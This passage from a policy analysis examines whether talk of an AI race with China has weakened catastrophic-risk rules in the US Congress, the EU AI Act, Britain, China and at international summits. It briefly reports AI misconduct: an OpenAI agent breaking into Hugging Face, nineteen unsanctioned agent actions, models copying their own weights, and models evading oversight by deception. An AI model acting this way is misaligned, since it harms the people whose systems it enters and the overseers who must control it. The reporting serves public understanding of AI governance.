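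Supporters mainly argued that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small companies, and that the resulting delay would help China. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, also pointed to the 1990s, when Congress regulated the internet lightly and American companies came to dominate it. The argument about fifty sets of rules is weaker for frontier models than for most software, because only a handful of companies can afford to train them and California's and New York's definitions are now almost identical.

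The Senate's budget procedure allows only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money. To receive certain federal funds, a state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Republican governors and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for protecting musicians from imitation, then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

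The Senate rejected the race argument for a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, although Republicans controlled the chamber and the president wanted the measure. But the senators who led the opposition were mostly defending children, artists and states' rights. A moratorium that spared laws on those subjects and blocked only laws on catastrophic risk might have won many more votes. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted laws on child safety but not those on catastrophic risk.

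### The bills of 2026

In January 2026 Representative Brett Guthrie told a committee that America was "in an AI arms race with China". The bill before the committee would have let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process critical minerals. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) collects similar cases. Andy Barr of Kentucky used the race to argue for more coal, and Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, used it to attack Trump for allowing chip sales to China. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that his colleagues "just keep saying it" without a strategy. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that politicians invoke it to "unlock" policies they should judge on their merits.

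Safety proposals in the same Congress ranged from voluntary guidelines to a complete ban. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced ten bills with support from both parties, according to Legis1. One, approved 29 to 0, would make the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, permanent in law. Another would have NIST keep a database of flaws in AI systems, like the one it already runs for ordinary software. Others covered education, research computing and the energy use of data centres. Most of the ten told agencies to develop voluntary guidelines or standards, so they would add few duties and leave those in California's and New York's laws in place.

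Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Republicans had rejected or blocked several of her party's priorities. In 2024 she had welcomed the veto of SB 1047 partly because she thought the issue belonged "at the federal level" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Wiener had answered that argument during the campaign, telling Government Technology that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". Two years later, Congress still had not enacted a binding safety duty for frontier developers.

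The most substantial attempt to combine preemption with safety was a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, described it in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft would replace differing state rules with one national standard. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and face penalties for not complying. Independent organisations would audit whether the safety practices worked, and state attorneys general could choose to help with enforcement.

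This would block the state controls but replace them with federal ones. The audits would go beyond what either state now requires, and people in the other 48 states would gain from a national rule. New Yorkers could lose their stricter reporting deadline and an office with power to write new rules. The quality of the auditors would matter a great deal. AI Now had criticised SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have let companies use a safety certification as a shield against lawsuits. Audits that can expose failures add to control, but protecting companies that pass from the consequences of a failure reduces it.

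Obernolte and Trahan justified their draft bill on competitive grounds. They wrote that other nations were shaping AI standards around their own interests and that America should not "cede that ground". The draft combined this competition over standards with duties on catastrophic risk, as one would expect from Smuha's argument. Because it was only a draft, it shows that the combination is politically possible but not that it can pass. It also suggests that supporters of preemption had to offer more than in 2025, when they had offered no federal safety rules in return. The likely reasons include the Senate's 99 votes and the alarm over Claude Mythos in April 2026.

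Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed halting new AI data centres until the country had strong safeguards, which would use industrial policy as leverage for safety.

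### Chips and Chinese models

Measures against China moved through committee more easily. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require certain advanced chips to have a security mechanism for verifying their location, so that officials could detect smuggling. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race". Meeks had his own bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips. Both bills are trade and security measures, though verifying chips' locations could also support a future agreement to limit dangerous training runs.

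Agreement on a bill's goal has not guaranteed its passage. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators removed it from the final bill in December, after opposition from Nvidia, and also rejected an attempt to add preemption of state AI laws. The Commerce Department put a condition similar to the GAIN AI Act's into its January 2026 export rules. In Congress, however, a company protecting its commercial interests had defeated an anti-China measure, as the sceptical view would predict.

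In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees shifted their focus from chips to models. They warned in a report that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models were cheap, adaptable and good. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. They also warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years.

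There is a safety argument for the recommended restriction, since a DeepSeek model readily complied with malicious requests in the US government's tests. But the restriction depends on where a model comes from, so a federal contractor could still use an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards if an American company published it. Public money might even have paid for that model. New York's law, by contrast, has no nationality test, so it would apply to a Chinese developer that met its thresholds and offered a frontier model in the state.

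The recommendations in the chairs' report are not binding. If Congress adopted them, it would be enacting industrial policy and a security measure against a rival. This would not count as displacement, because it would not replace an existing safety control. It could still affect safety legislation indirectly, because members of Congress who voted to exclude Chinese models could tell voters they had acted on AI risk.

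### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Members began preparing before then, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). House Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to reduce the most serious risks while keeping America competitive. Whitesides rejected the idea that Congress must choose between doing nothing and banning AI.

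Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a permanent committee of both houses modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. Like Sanders, she has called for a pause in advanced AI. Opponents answered that a pause would put America behind in the race with China, an argument still used against the strictest proposals.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a position between the two. He said he would be open to a verifiable and "truly global" pause that included China, but thought one unlikely. Without one, he wanted strong regulation in democracies, combined with chip controls, better security at the labs and action against distillation, to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing". On this reasoning, measures against China make it easier to adopt safety rules at home. The danger is that Congress passes only the measures against China, since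 members of both parties already agree on many of them.

Even with new majorities in Congress, a federal safety law would need Trump's signature unless two thirds of each house voted to override his veto. His administration's March 2026 framework asked for preemption without new duties on developers. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, doubts that such a law will reach the president. He said technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns, and he did not expect Congress to "bite the hand that feeds it".

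## Laws and institutions in the European Union, Britain and China

Other governments have also promised to lead in AI, but most of them are behind the United States and work through different institutions. If competitive framing generally pushes safety rules aside, it should also do so in the European Union, Britain and China.

In the European Union, the framing changed while the leader stayed the same, which is close to the comparison that the American record lacks. Ursula von der Leyen has headed the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, since 2019. In her first term, the Commission presented strict AI rules as Europe's way to lead the world. In her second, which began in late 2024, it has talked more about catching up. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 elections also moved the European Parliament to the right and brought in new commissioners.

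### Leading by writing the rules

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Margrethe Vestager, one of its vice-presidents, said the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, called it "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers to lead the global AI race". The Commission still writes on its *AI Act* web page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

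These officials wanted Europe to win the contest over standards, but the law probably covers catastrophic risk more because of ChatGPT's release than because of that ambition. The 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use. It banned a few practices, such as scoring citizens' behaviour, and put duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on general-purpose models later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. OpenAI had released ChatGPT by then, while the talk of leadership had stayed much the same.

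Governments' desire to protect national AI companies nearly kept the chapter on general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The final law kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful models.

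### Duties for models with systemic risk

Those heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers risks that come specifically from the most capable models and could spread widely. These risks may harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

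The Commission still presumes that a model belongs in this category if it reaches the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to the copy of the amended law in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is less dangerous than one would expect from its compute, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that is below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object.

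Developers must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including "adversarial testing", which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

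That wording leaves a lot open, so independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to CSET, companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess it again.

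If tests showed that a new model gave a beginner substantial help in growing a pathogen, the developer might remove some of the training data, add a filter and repeat the tests. Under the code, it could not release the model until the remaining risk was acceptable. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also commits signatories to methods that are at least state of the art in most cases, and to evaluations "along the entire model lifecycle".

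The code's incident deadlines are shorter than California's in most cases. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Under SB 53, this counts as a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

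The European system also has gaps. Companies decide how much risk is acceptable, although they must justify the decision to the Commission's AI Office. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still obey the law, but they have to show compliance in some other way. The AI Act also exempts AI for military and national security purposes, where a race between states would be most intense.

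The Commission has strong formal powers over these developers. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to demand information, get access to models for testing, order developers to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a developer with €20 billion in sales could owe €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

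### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that von der Leyen had commissioned. Draghi found that about 70 percent of the most important AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. He blamed fragmented markets, a lack of investment, and regulation, counting around 100 EU laws on technology.

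Von der Leyen adopted much of this language. She told a Paris audience in February 2025 that "the AI race is far from over". Two months later the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which is almost entirely industrial policy. In it, the Commission promised up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips for training large models, and aimed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

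The Commission also announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI liability directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to sue by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission's official reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure was behind the decision and cited competitiveness.

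This withdrawal removed a protection that had been proposed but never enacted. A separate directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, so some victims will still have a claim. Liability might also have made developers more careful about catastrophic risks, but a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage.

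In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act, covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. In September Draghi called for a pause only for high-risk uses. He thought the first rules and the code of practice had caused no major trouble.

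Two months later, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed roughly what Draghi had suggested. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed, cut and kept

The omnibus became law in July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table shows the status of the main duties in early December 2026.

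| Duty | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ operations | In force | Unchanged |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | The Commission could approve it by a formal legal act | The Commission only publishes an assessment of it |
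| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Under machinery law, with similar requirements due by August 2028 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Companies support learning, with no set level |
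| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From August 2026 | From December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

Legislators delayed or cut some duties, but not those for systemic risk. The omnibus, whose operative text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which define systemic risk and impose these duties. The change to the code of practice is at most a slight softening, because the code never had the force of law.

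Most of what legislators delayed concerns everyday harms. But the high-risk uses also include AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as transport networks, where a failure could kill many people. The duties for those components now start 16 months later than planned.

The omnibus also contains stricter rules. Its ban on sexual images followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, which users had asked to undress real people in photographs. The omnibus gives the AI Office direct authority over most systems that developers build on their own models, which would include most popular chatbots. The office can inspect these developers' premises in the EU and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

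Competitiveness is a smaller theme in the text than in the speeches. Only one of the 47 recitals, the numbered paragraphs that set out the law's purpose, gives it as a reason. The main stated reason for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, which was true. The European Parliament records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. The Commission might therefore have delayed these duties even if it had no interest in a race. The weaker rule on staff training is harder to explain this way, since legislators justified it by citing the burden on companies.

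In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) wants deeper cuts and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The delayed duties will take effect in December 2027 unless legislators postpone them again. Her complaint counts against a strong version of the displacement argument, because the Commission adopted the language of competition but left most of the law in place.

### Why the systemic-risk duties survived

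The systemic-risk duties apply to a handful of developers, most of them American, while the high-risk duties apply to European banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers. A European politician who wants to catch up with America gains little by relieving American companies, so that ambition can favour cutting the high-risk duties and keeping the systemic-risk ones. This fits the sceptical view that interests determine a rule's content, but it also suggests that rivalry can protect a safety rule that applies mainly to foreign companies.

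Timing probably also contributed to the Commission's original decision to leave these duties alone. Developers had already started to comply by November 2025, and the code of practice filled in for the missing standards. The frightening events of 2026 cannot explain that decision, because the Commission made it five months before Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos.

Those events did affect enforcement. An OpenAI agent broke into the company Hugging Face in July, shortly before the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. On 3 August, in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), officials mentioned recent public concern about cybersecurity and about AI acting outside human control.

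*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

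Weak enforcement can soften a law even if its text stays the same. The EU AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Legislators specified in the omnibus that the office should have adequate resources, but left the amount to the ordinary budget process.

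The Commission also prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its powers if these fail. That may be sensible with so few staff. In November 2026 campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders urging them to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Even they appealed to competitiveness, arguing that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

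### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain has no equivalent of the systemic-risk duties. In 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily and cannot stop a release.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won, and in January 2025 the new government adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan instead of publishing a bill. The plan called for 20 times as much public computing power by 2030 and for zones where data centres would get permits faster. It aimed to make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker". It also recommended continued support for the institute.

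In February 2025, three days after an AI summit in Paris, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the interior ministry, would study how criminals use AI to commit fraud, carry out cyberattacks and create images of child abuse. The institute would also work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth, and insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

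He was largely right with regard to catastrophic risk. The institute still tests whether models help with chemical and biological weapons or hacking, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. It also still studies loss of control, which the word "security" might seem to exclude. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. That December it reported that leading models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents, which is further evidence that it did not limit its work to threats from people.

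The remit no longer covers everyday harm. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that the government had removed bias from its scope. Someone denied a loan by biased software has less reason to welcome the new name than someone worried about engineered viruses.

The British case therefore weakens the argument that a security frame leaves out dangers with no enemy behind them. But it concerns research and voluntary tests, which cost companies little. Labour had promised binding duties, which would have cost them more, but had not imposed them by December 2026. Ministers were giving priority to an international agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact. The growth plan replaced the promise of a safety law rather than an existing law. Britain's wish to stay close to Washington and attract American investment could explain the delay just as well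 as any belief in a race.

### China combines promotion with control

China's leaders have treated controlling AI as part of their plan to lead in it from the beginning. In its 2017 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. It also called for the first AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security, by 2025. Four texts show how this combination of control and leadership has developed.

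| Text | Industrial measures | Controls | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Targets for the size of the industry, and world leadership by 2030 | Calls for laws, ethical rules and security assessment | Directs officials |
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Encouragement for Chinese chips and algorithms | Bans on certain content, and security assessments for many public services | Binds companies |
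| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, revised 2025 | Almost none | Advice on many risks, including weapons and loss of control | Voluntary |
| "AI Plus" plan, 2025 | AI agents and devices to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 | General instructions to make AI safer | Directs officials |

Only the 2023 measures bind developers directly. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. These security assessments delayed Baidu's chatbot. The model's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state.

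A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that officials look for, in five groups: violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Assessors put test questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. To stop developers from passing with a model that refuses everything, the standard limits refusals of harmless questions to 5 percent.

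None of the 31 risks is specifically about help with biological weapons or about AI escaping human control. The standard tells developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make such weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these dangers. A refusal rate of 95 percent would be poor protection against them anyway, because someone who asked a model for help with a pathogen in 20 different ways could expect it to answer once.

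Whether an assessment is required also depends more on political risk than on physical danger. The measures exempt technology that is not offered to the public, so a company that develops a powerful biology model for its own research generally does not need an assessment, while a chatbot that writes poems for millions of people does.

Chinese officials do know about the larger dangers. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of it. It recommends safeguards against both, but no company has to adopt them. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Beijing has had no need to rename anything.)

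Commercial ambition softened China's binding rules before they took effect. The internet regulator's April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final version only required them to take effective steps to improve their data, and it dropped the retraining deadline. It also added an exemption for research and passages encouraging domestic chips. The economic planning agency and several other ministries joined the regulator in issuing the final version.

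In 2025, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described a longer cycle in which the Chinese government tightens control over AI when it believes the country is technologically strong and loosens it when the economy is weak or China seems to be falling behind. By their account, ChatGPT's release during an economic slowdown led the government to loosen control. Tightening control from a position of strength is roughly what supporters of staying ahead expect of a country with a comfortable lead, but in China the extra control has mostly applied to speech and large technology companies.

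Domestic institutions explain China's content rules better than rivalry does, because the Communist Party's concern with political stability is much older than the AI race. Rivalry is the better explanation for the research exemption and the support for chips. The aims of stability and competitiveness conflict less than they might, because officials can promote AI in factories and laboratories while controlling what the public reads. Neither aim covers catastrophic risk, since a dangerous model might be useful to industry and produce nothing objectionable in public.

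### The four shifts compared

The table covers changes in control over catastrophic risk, with everyday harms mentioned only where they explain the result.

| Shift | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | None so far: industrial spending grew while the systemic-risk duties stayed | No binding control to displace, but a growth plan came and a promised law did not | None: industrial plans and content rules grew together |
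| Narrowing | None: the code still covers all four main risks | None: the institute dropped bias but kept weapons, hacking and loss of control | None: the binding rules never dealt specifically with weapons or loss of control |
| Softening | Slight, in the code's legal status and in the delay for critical infrastructure | None in the tests, which were always voluntary | Between the draft and final measures of 2023, mostly on content |
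| Blocking | Member states generally cannot add their own requirements, but EU duties apply instead | None | None |

Of the three, only the European Union had a binding control designed for catastrophic risk, so it is the only test of whether competitive framing removes one. The control survived about two years of such framing. Biden's reporting duty lasted only 15 months, but Trump could revoke it alone, whereas changing the AI Act requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the member states. Some of the difference between the EU and the United States may therefore be due to procedure rather than competitive framing.

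Industrial policy expanded in all three places, as one would expect from governments that want to lead. Britain and China have never had binding duties on catastrophic risk. A study of repealed safety rules alone would therefore miss that developers in both countries have fewer legal duties concerning catastrophic risk than those selling in the European Union.

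## Summit declarations and rival international bodies

No single government can regulate every developer of dangerous AI, so governments have also tried to agree on safety at international summits. Four summits between November 2023 and February 2026 ended in declarations. None is legally binding, but comparing them shows whether governments stopped naming catastrophic risks as talk of an AI race grew.

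| Summit | Catastrophic risks named | What governments undertook | Access, investment and growth | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | To study the risks together, write national policies to address them and support a research network | A minor theme | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
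| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | To share testing practices and aim to propose risk thresholds before the next summit | Two of the three main themes | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China signed neither text |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | To set up a platform for public-interest AI and a network to study AI's effect on jobs | Most of the text | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
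| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | To "take note" of voluntary projects | Almost all of the text | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, Britain and China |

### How the wording changed

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warn that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They agree that developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only "encourage" companies to be open about how they handle the danger.

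Six months later in Seoul, leaders gave safety, innovation and inclusivity equal weight and named no particular catastrophe. Their ministers met the next day and were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces both texts, the ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in getting chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define when such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The passage on weapons does not cover governments that use AI to build them, although a race between states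 makes that danger more pressing.

Companies made the strongest promise in Seoul. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. The British government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that they also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. Each company sets its own threshold, and no authority enforces the promise. California's SB 53 later gave this kind of promise legal force.

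The Paris statement did not include the thresholds the ministers had planned. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" as well as open and inclusive, and they praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but named no catastrophic risk. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that many companies had kept their promise to publish a framework by then. None presented one at the summit, preferring to show new products. Dario Amodei called the event a "missed opportunity".

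*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks, but in New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Only one of the declaration's seven main sections is about security, and the measures it endorses include voluntary ones led by industry. The other six cover access to AI, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency.

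Companies' promises changed too. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes pledges companies made in New Delhi, including a pledge to provide evidence on jobs, skills and productivity. Such evidence could help governments prepare for unemployment, but it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

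The earlier summits created no binding duties, so the later ones had none to soften. But the ministers' plan to agree on thresholds, which governments might later have written into law, disappeared.

### Vance in Paris

US Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known speech of the four summits on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. He told the audience he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), includes his most quoted line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that it would be won with reliable power plants and chip factories.

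Vance promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He invited other countries to follow the American model of light regulation and complained about European rules on privacy and online content. Without naming China, he warned against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian governments, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

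In this version of staying ahead, America wins by selling its technology to the world. Vance also made an argument against safety rules that would apply even if American companies competed only with each other. He argued that established companies often ask for regulation, so governments should check whether it would protect the public or just those companies.

### Two refusals for different reasons

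The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement. The statement contained no commitment on catastrophic risk, so their refusals do not show that either government rejected safety commitments to win a race.

The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign the declaration, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections match the administration's positions on many subjects besides AI. Worldcrunch connects the refusal to Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, which suggests he might have refused to sign a similar text about another technology.

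The British government's complaint was almost the opposite. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and thought the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington's lead, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated the security explanation in a letter that July and added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation.

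Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, which fits this explanation. But a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on governance and does not address the hard questions of national security. If those gaps were reason enough to refuse the Paris declaration, Britain should have refused this one too. A wish to avoid differing from the United States would explain both decisions, since the United States refused the Paris declaration and endorsed the New Delhi one. At the time of the Paris summit, Britain was also trying to stay on good terms with Trump over steel tariffs.

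The American change of position is easier to understand because the New Delhi text refers to national sovereignty and keeps everything voluntary. The administration could sign it without accepting any new limit on American companies.

### The contest to host AI governance

By 2025, governments were also competing over which institutions would discuss AI and who would lead them. In July, three days after Trump released his AI Action Plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It called for shared computing infrastructure, open-source AI and help for developing countries. It also called for risk assessments and for countries to share information about threats, but imposed no duties on developers.

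At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). China presents the organisation as open to everyone rather than as an exclusive club, and promises to help its partners build their own AI.

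The United States offers its technology to partners on different terms. Under an order Trump signed in July 2025, the government helps American companies sell packages of chips, models and software abroad. That December, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries seeking to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By June 2026, the group's nonbinding declaration had 24 signatories, and 34 countries had joined the United States in a separate statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The first grants are modest, at $1 million to $50 million each, and begin with a pilot project to speed shipments through Panama's ports.

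Some observers see China's diplomacy as a threat to American leadership. Reuters, for example, reported in July 2026 that President Xi was presenting China as the leader of a new AI order and challenging American dominance. A government that relies on Chinese models and trains its officials in Shanghai might well side with China later in the contest over technical standards.

So far the threat looks limited. Tanner and colleagues summarise an off-the-record discussion among experts, some of whom thought the new organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. It had no Western members and few African ones. China had done more to help other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. The experts also doubted what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public roadmap. After the Commerce Department's export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline, many of Pax Silica's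 members wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models.

The United Nations is the third possible host. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states. The United States took part only at the working level, and its representative spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

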